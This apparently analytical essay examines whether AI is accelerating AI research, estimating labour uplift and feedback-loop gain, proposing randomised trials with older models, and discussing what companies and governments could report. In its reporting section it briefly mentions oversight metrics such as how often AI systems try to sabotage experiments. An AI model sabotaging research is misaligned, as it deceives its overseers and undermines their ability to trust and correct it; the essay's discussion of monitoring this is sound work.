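Cotra calls the estimate very uncertain, and it is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. The table below leaves out the allowance for ideas getting harder to find. The starting case uses Redwood Research's assumption that algorithms account for two thirds of progress.

| Assumption | Required labour uplift |
|---|---|
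| Pace doubled entirely by AI, labour and compute equally important | 6.3 |
| AI causes only 80 per cent of the increase | 4.8 |
| The same, but the pace rose only 1.3-fold | 1.8 |
| The same, but the pace rose 3-fold | 11.6 |
| Pace doubled by AI, algorithms account for nearly all progress | 4 |
| Pace doubled by AI, labour has an exponent of 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Pace doubled by AI, labour has an exponent of 0.3 | 21 |

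If Kaplan is right about algorithms, four is a better starting point than six. The answer also depends on METR's judgement that AI causes most of the increase. Part of the reasoning, as Rodriguez summarises it in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, is that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted so long.

The allowance for harder ideas can matter more than anything in the table. A company whose algorithms are six months ahead of schedule faces problems it would otherwise have met six months later, with more people and chips. If research effort normally triples every year, the company needs √3, or about 1.7, times as much effort just to keep its old pace. If compute stays on its old schedule, the whole increase must come from labour, which must therefore triple.

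If algorithms have been improving at twice the old rate for six months, the required uplift is 4 × 3 = 12, close to Cotra's answer. If they have been improving at 2.5 times the old rate over the same period, they are nine months ahead of the old trend and the required uplift is about 33, far more than even people at Anthropic report. So either AI's large contribution began less than six months ago, or something else, perhaps experimental compute, also grew unusually fast.

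The calculation also bears on the dispute about how much experimental compute limits research. If the elasticity between labour and compute is 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, and no amount of uplift would make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. So if METR is right about the pace and its cause, experimental compute can't have limited Anthropic that strictly, unless the company was also getting more of it than expected from its old trend.

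### Strong help and diminishing returns

Linch treats the gap between a tenfold uplift and a doubled pace as a sign that AI is helping even more than the headline figure suggests. But the gap also means that most of the uplift does not translate into faster progress. If tenfold labour doubles the pace, each doubling of labour makes progress only about 23 per cent faster. Linch's sequence of twofold, fourfold and eightfold speed-ups would therefore require tenfold, hundredfold and thousandfold uplifts.

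If the true uplift is only threefold, diminishing returns are weaker and the prospects for acceleration are better. Threefold labour would have doubled the pace, and ninefold labour would double it again. Some people cite both the doubled pace and the twelvefold uplift from polls as evidence of a runaway loop, but for a given increase in pace, a larger uplift is partly evidence against one because it implies stronger diminishing returns.

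Narayanan argues that people who use similar models end up with similar ideas, which may also reduce how much AI helps research. Ten times the output may then yield much less than ten times as many useful ideas.

Progress could also keep accelerating despite diminishing returns, because uplift may be growing exponentially. If each doubling of uplift made progress 23 per cent faster, a doubling every four months, which would fit the polls The Indian Express describes, would almost double the pace again within a year, before allowing for the ideas used up. A doubling every two years would raise the pace by only about 11 per cent a year.

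## Measurements that would tell the explanations apart

Estimates of the loop gain range from about 0.1 to above one, mostly because nobody has measured how much more research a company gets done when its models improve. The table shows what each hypothesis predicts for six things a company could measure.

| Measurement | No material loop | Damped loop | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
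| Pace when staff lose access to AI | Hardly changes | Falls | Falls |
| Timing of the speed-up | Follows money, chips or new methods, whenever staff adopted AI | Follows adoption after a delay, then stops growing | Follows adoption after a delay and keeps growing |
| Companies that automate more, compared with similar ones that automate less | Same pace | Faster by a ratio that settles down | Faster by a growing ratio, unless rivals copy them |
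| Progress per unit of compute and staff, once both stop growing | Falls as ideas get harder to find | Falls more slowly | Rises |
| Extra research effort per added point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) | Close to zero | Up to about 15 per cent | More than about 15 per cent |
| Pace over successive model generations | Rises only if outside inputs grow faster | Rises, then levels off | Keeps rising, even with fixed inputs |

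The 15 per cent threshold that Cunningham and colleagues calculated depends on their estimate of the return to research.

Taking AI away from researchers could rule out the first hypothesis, but it couldn't show whether the loop sustains itself, because researchers would slow down in either kind of loop. To find that out, a company would have to measure the extra research effort per point, or stop hiring and buying chips and see what happens. No company is likely to do the second on purpose.

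### Why watching the pace may not be enough

Waiting to see whether the pace levels off could take many years if the loop gain is close to one. For example, two companies might have gains of 0.95 and 1.05 and the same elasticities as in the earlier growth example. Both are tripling their algorithmic efficiency every year when they stop hiring and buying chips. Each further doubling of efficiency then changes the growth rate by 1.7 per cent, down at the damped company and up at the self-sustaining one.

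After three years, the damped company is still improving at 92 per cent of its original rate, and the other at 109 per cent. If both started at 15 points a year on a capability index, they have gained 43 and 47 points. A single model's score could easily differ from the trend by 3 points, so anyone who didn't know the exact starting pace would see two nearly straight lines.

Real companies keep growing, so both loops accelerate. If research effort would triple every year without AI, adding a feedback loop with a gain of 0.95 makes progress 1.67 times as fast after one year, and a gain of 1.05 makes it 1.80 times as fast. The damped loop eventually levels off, but only at 20 times the old pace. The trend is much more useful if the gain is far from one, since gains of 0.5 and 1.5 would make the pace after one year 1.27 and 2.7 times the old one.

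The loop's gain can also change before anyone has measured it, as in Burtsev's scenario of a loop that barely crosses the threshold. He therefore recommends measuring the parts of the loop over several development cycles: how much research productivity rises when AI improves, how much of that benefit reaches the next model, how long a cycle takes, and how quickly the problems get harder.

### Giving some teams an older model

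Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial of the benefit from more capable models. A company could randomly choose half its research teams to get its newest model and leave the rest with an older one, while every team kept its usual chips. After three months, the company would compare how much training compute each team's improvements saved.

The two models should be far apart in capability. Suppose luck typically makes a team's results twice as good or half as good as the average. If the models were one ECI point apart, the company would have to distinguish a gain of 15 per cent from the 9 per cent that Cunningham and colleagues inferred from Anthropic's surveys. It would need nearly a thousand teams in each group for the difference to reach two standard errors. If the models were eight points apart, the same rates would compound to gains of about threefold and twofold,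 and about 15 teams in each group would be enough.

If the newer model doubles a team's output, half the company's teams work at half speed for the 13 weeks of the trial, and the company loses about three weeks of research. That is a large loss for a company in a race, but it is small compared with the effort companies put into research whose results they can't interpret.

The trial would probably underestimate the benefit, because teams with the older model would still use code and results that their colleagues produced with the newer one. They might also put off hard tasks until the trial ended, as many of METR's developers did. But a team that resented getting the older model might work less hard, which would inflate the estimate. Equal progress in both groups would be strong evidence against a material loop, while a twofold difference would favour a damped one.

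*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related design that compares people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks. This would show where people still contribute. But human skill varies, so it would be hard to compare one year's results with the next year's.

### Handing out chips and AI labour at random

A trial could also test whether a shortage of experimental compute limits the loop. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams random amounts of labour and compute, but warn that this is expensive. Varying the number of AI agents instead of the number of people would be cheaper. A company could spend even less by asking its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

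Doubling research labour is too small a change to learn much from. If labour and compute are equally important, doubling labour raises research effort by 41 per cent when the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, and by 33 per cent when it is 0.5. A tenfold increase would raise effort 3.2-fold or 1.8-fold, which is much easier to tell apart. A company could run this trial with ten times as many agents, although no company could hire ten times as many researchers for it.

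Asking managers what they could do with more staff or chips is a poor substitute for a real trial, because they compete for both all year and have reasons to exaggerate. A trial can mislead in other ways. A team that gets more chips may have a backlog of good experiments, which would make compute look more valuable in the first few weeks than it is in the long run. A single team with ten times the agents also won't run into all the duplicated work that would occur if every team had them. The main drawback of a trial is that chips go to teams that wouldn't otherwise have got them.

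If ten times as many agents made almost no extra progress without more chips, more AI labour alone couldn't drive a feedback loop. Better models might still drive one by choosing experiments more carefully, so the company should vary the model as well as the number of agents.

### Comparing the weeks before and after a release

The easiest design is to compare researchers' progress before and after they start using a new model, and companies may soon have to observe a waiting period that would make this possible. Rediff's *Why Anthropic Wants A 'Speed Limit' On AI's Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that Anthropic has voluntarily committed to wait 14 days between training a model and using it to train the next. Dario Amodei has proposed 60 to 90 days for frontier models. During the wait, staff still use the old model to build the new one's successor, so their progress could serve as the baseline.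 Two weeks is probably too short, since many experiments take longer, but 90 days might be enough.

Staff may run many more agents once they have a new model. According to Inc. Russia, each OpenAI researcher now directs agents that do almost six eight-hour days of work per day on average, up from about half a day at the start of the year. A simple before-and-after comparison would not separate the benefit of a better model from the benefit of the extra chips that run these agents. Researchers might also save difficult work for the new model, which would make the weeks before its release look unusually slow.

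A company could avoid much of this by fixing the number of agents and releasing the model to its teams in random order. Even then, one release would prove little, because a training run might fail or a shipment of chips might arrive in the same month. Several releases with no increase in research output would be strong evidence against a loop. An increase would confirm only that better models help researchers, and the company would have to wait for the next model to see how much that help had improved it.

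### Tracing each improvement to its source

A company could instead start from a finished model and record who proposed, coded, tested and approved each change that made it better than the previous model. It could measure how much each change mattered by retraining small versions of the model without that change. This takes compute, and changes that matter only in very large training runs would look worthless in the small versions.

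The savings credited to each method also need not add up to the total. Suppose two methods each cut the compute needed by 30 per cent when used alone, and by 40 per cent when used together. Removing either one from the final recipe raises the compute from 60 to 70 per cent of the original, so each seems to save 10 points. That leaves 20 of the 40 points saved credited to neither method.

Most improvements will have more than one discoverer. If a researcher has a hunch and agents test it in a day instead of a month, the researcher may be recorded as the discoverer, even though AI made the improvement arrive sooner. A small share of discoveries credited to AI would be evidence against autonomous AI research, but it would count against a loop in which AI assists people only if people's own discoveries were also arriving no faster than before. A large share can overstate how much AI sped up research,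 because a person might have found the same improvement a week later. Researchers who want credit also have a reason to understate AI's role, while companies that want to sell AI have a reason to overstate it.

### What companies could report

Outsiders can't run any of these tests, so several groups have asked the companies for regular figures. In October, the RAND paper *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found no systematic reporting on how much of their research companies have automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how far improvements in models trace back to ideas from AI.

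A month earlier, Anthropic had published figures of its own. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies report what share of their research AI performs, how they allocate compute, and how well people oversee AI agents. According to Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, Anthropic encouraged its competitors to share similar numbers. Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of research, meaning tasks where Claude can do most of the work from a high-level prompt under human supervision. This figure from one company at one point in time is useful, but other companies might define "leads" differently.

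Chan and colleagues offer a longer list of 14 metrics and discuss what could go wrong with them. The easiest for companies to collect include the number of researchers, how research compute is used, and the share of research spending that goes to compute instead of people. Even headcount is hard to interpret. Automation might let a company manage with fewer researchers, but it might also make each researcher more valuable until no tasks need humans, so headcount could rise before it falls.

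They also suggest using software to classify what is on researchers' screens. If people spent less time coding and running experiments and more time directing and checking AI, that would be strong evidence of automation, and more reliable than researchers' own accounts. Another metric, the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, tracks progress directly but can't show whether AI, better data or larger training runs caused it. Many of the other metrics concern oversight, such as how often AI systems try to sabotage experiments.

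These figures would measure how much companies have automated, not the loop gain. A company could automate nearly everything and still get little extra research from the next model. The data Cunningham and colleagues ask for would be more useful here because each item corresponds to a term in their formula. They want to know the training compute of models released since 2024, how much more efficient methods have become at several model sizes, the share of technical advances that AI produces, and what companies spend on each research input.

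The spending figures matter because, if a company divides its budget sensibly,

growth of research effort = (staff share × growth of staff) + (experiment share × growth of experimental compute) + (AI share × growth of AI labour)

with growth rates on a logarithmic scale. Suppose staff grow 2.5-fold a year, experimental compute 3.3-fold and AI labour 30-fold, while algorithms become six times as efficient. If staff take 30 per cent of spending and AI labour 10 per cent, research effort grows 3.8-fold. With the 9 per cent response from before, the loop gain is about 0.76. If staff take 25 per cent and AI labour 30 per cent, effort grows sixfold and the gain is only 0.57. Companies could settle this by publishing a few percentages, though the calculation also assumes steady growth, which such a rapid rise in AI labour would disturb.

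The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Technical primer* on 30 November 2026. The primer introduces the subject to general readers, notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up, and discusses what evidence would help governments and the public keep track. In a letter to the prime minister published the same day, AISI conceded that many of the available statistics come from developers' own assessments, according to Inc. Russia. AISI plans to draft voluntary transparency standards for automated research. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street promises details before the next G20 meeting.

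### The case for secrecy

Anthropic's argument for redacting parts of METR's report also applies here, since a record of what improved a model shows others how to improve theirs. Chan and colleagues accept that several of their metrics are sensitive. Disclosing how a company uses AI in its biggest decisions could reveal its strategy, and a list of sabotage attempts could expose weaknesses in its security. Other figures, such as the proportion of AI-written code that is defective, would mainly be embarrassing, which is a weaker reason to hide them.

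OpenAI has published at least one commercially useful figure, its models' perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. In Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that this gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but he considers shared safety measures more urgent.

According to the figures, OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then improved a great deal from GPT-5.3 onwards. The improvement began roughly when OpenAI's staff started to rely on coding agents, as a feedback loop would predict. But a larger training run also lowers perplexity, so outsiders would also need to know how much compute was used to train each model to tell the two explanations apart.

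Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry totals. This would protect individual companies but prevent the public from comparing those that automate more with those that automate less. Rediff reports that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data, and that one of the company's policy staff compared the arrangement to bank supervisors working inside banks. Evaluators with that access could check a randomised trial without publishing the methods involved.

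The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, goes to the other extreme with a plan for the United States and China to regulate frontier AI jointly. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that under this plan anyone could see almost anything an AI researcher can see, and run the same experiments. This would make it much easier to trace improvements, but it depends on an international agreement that doesn't exist. A company could much sooner publish the result of a trial with old and new models, since the result is a single ratio and would reveal very little to a rival about how to train a model.
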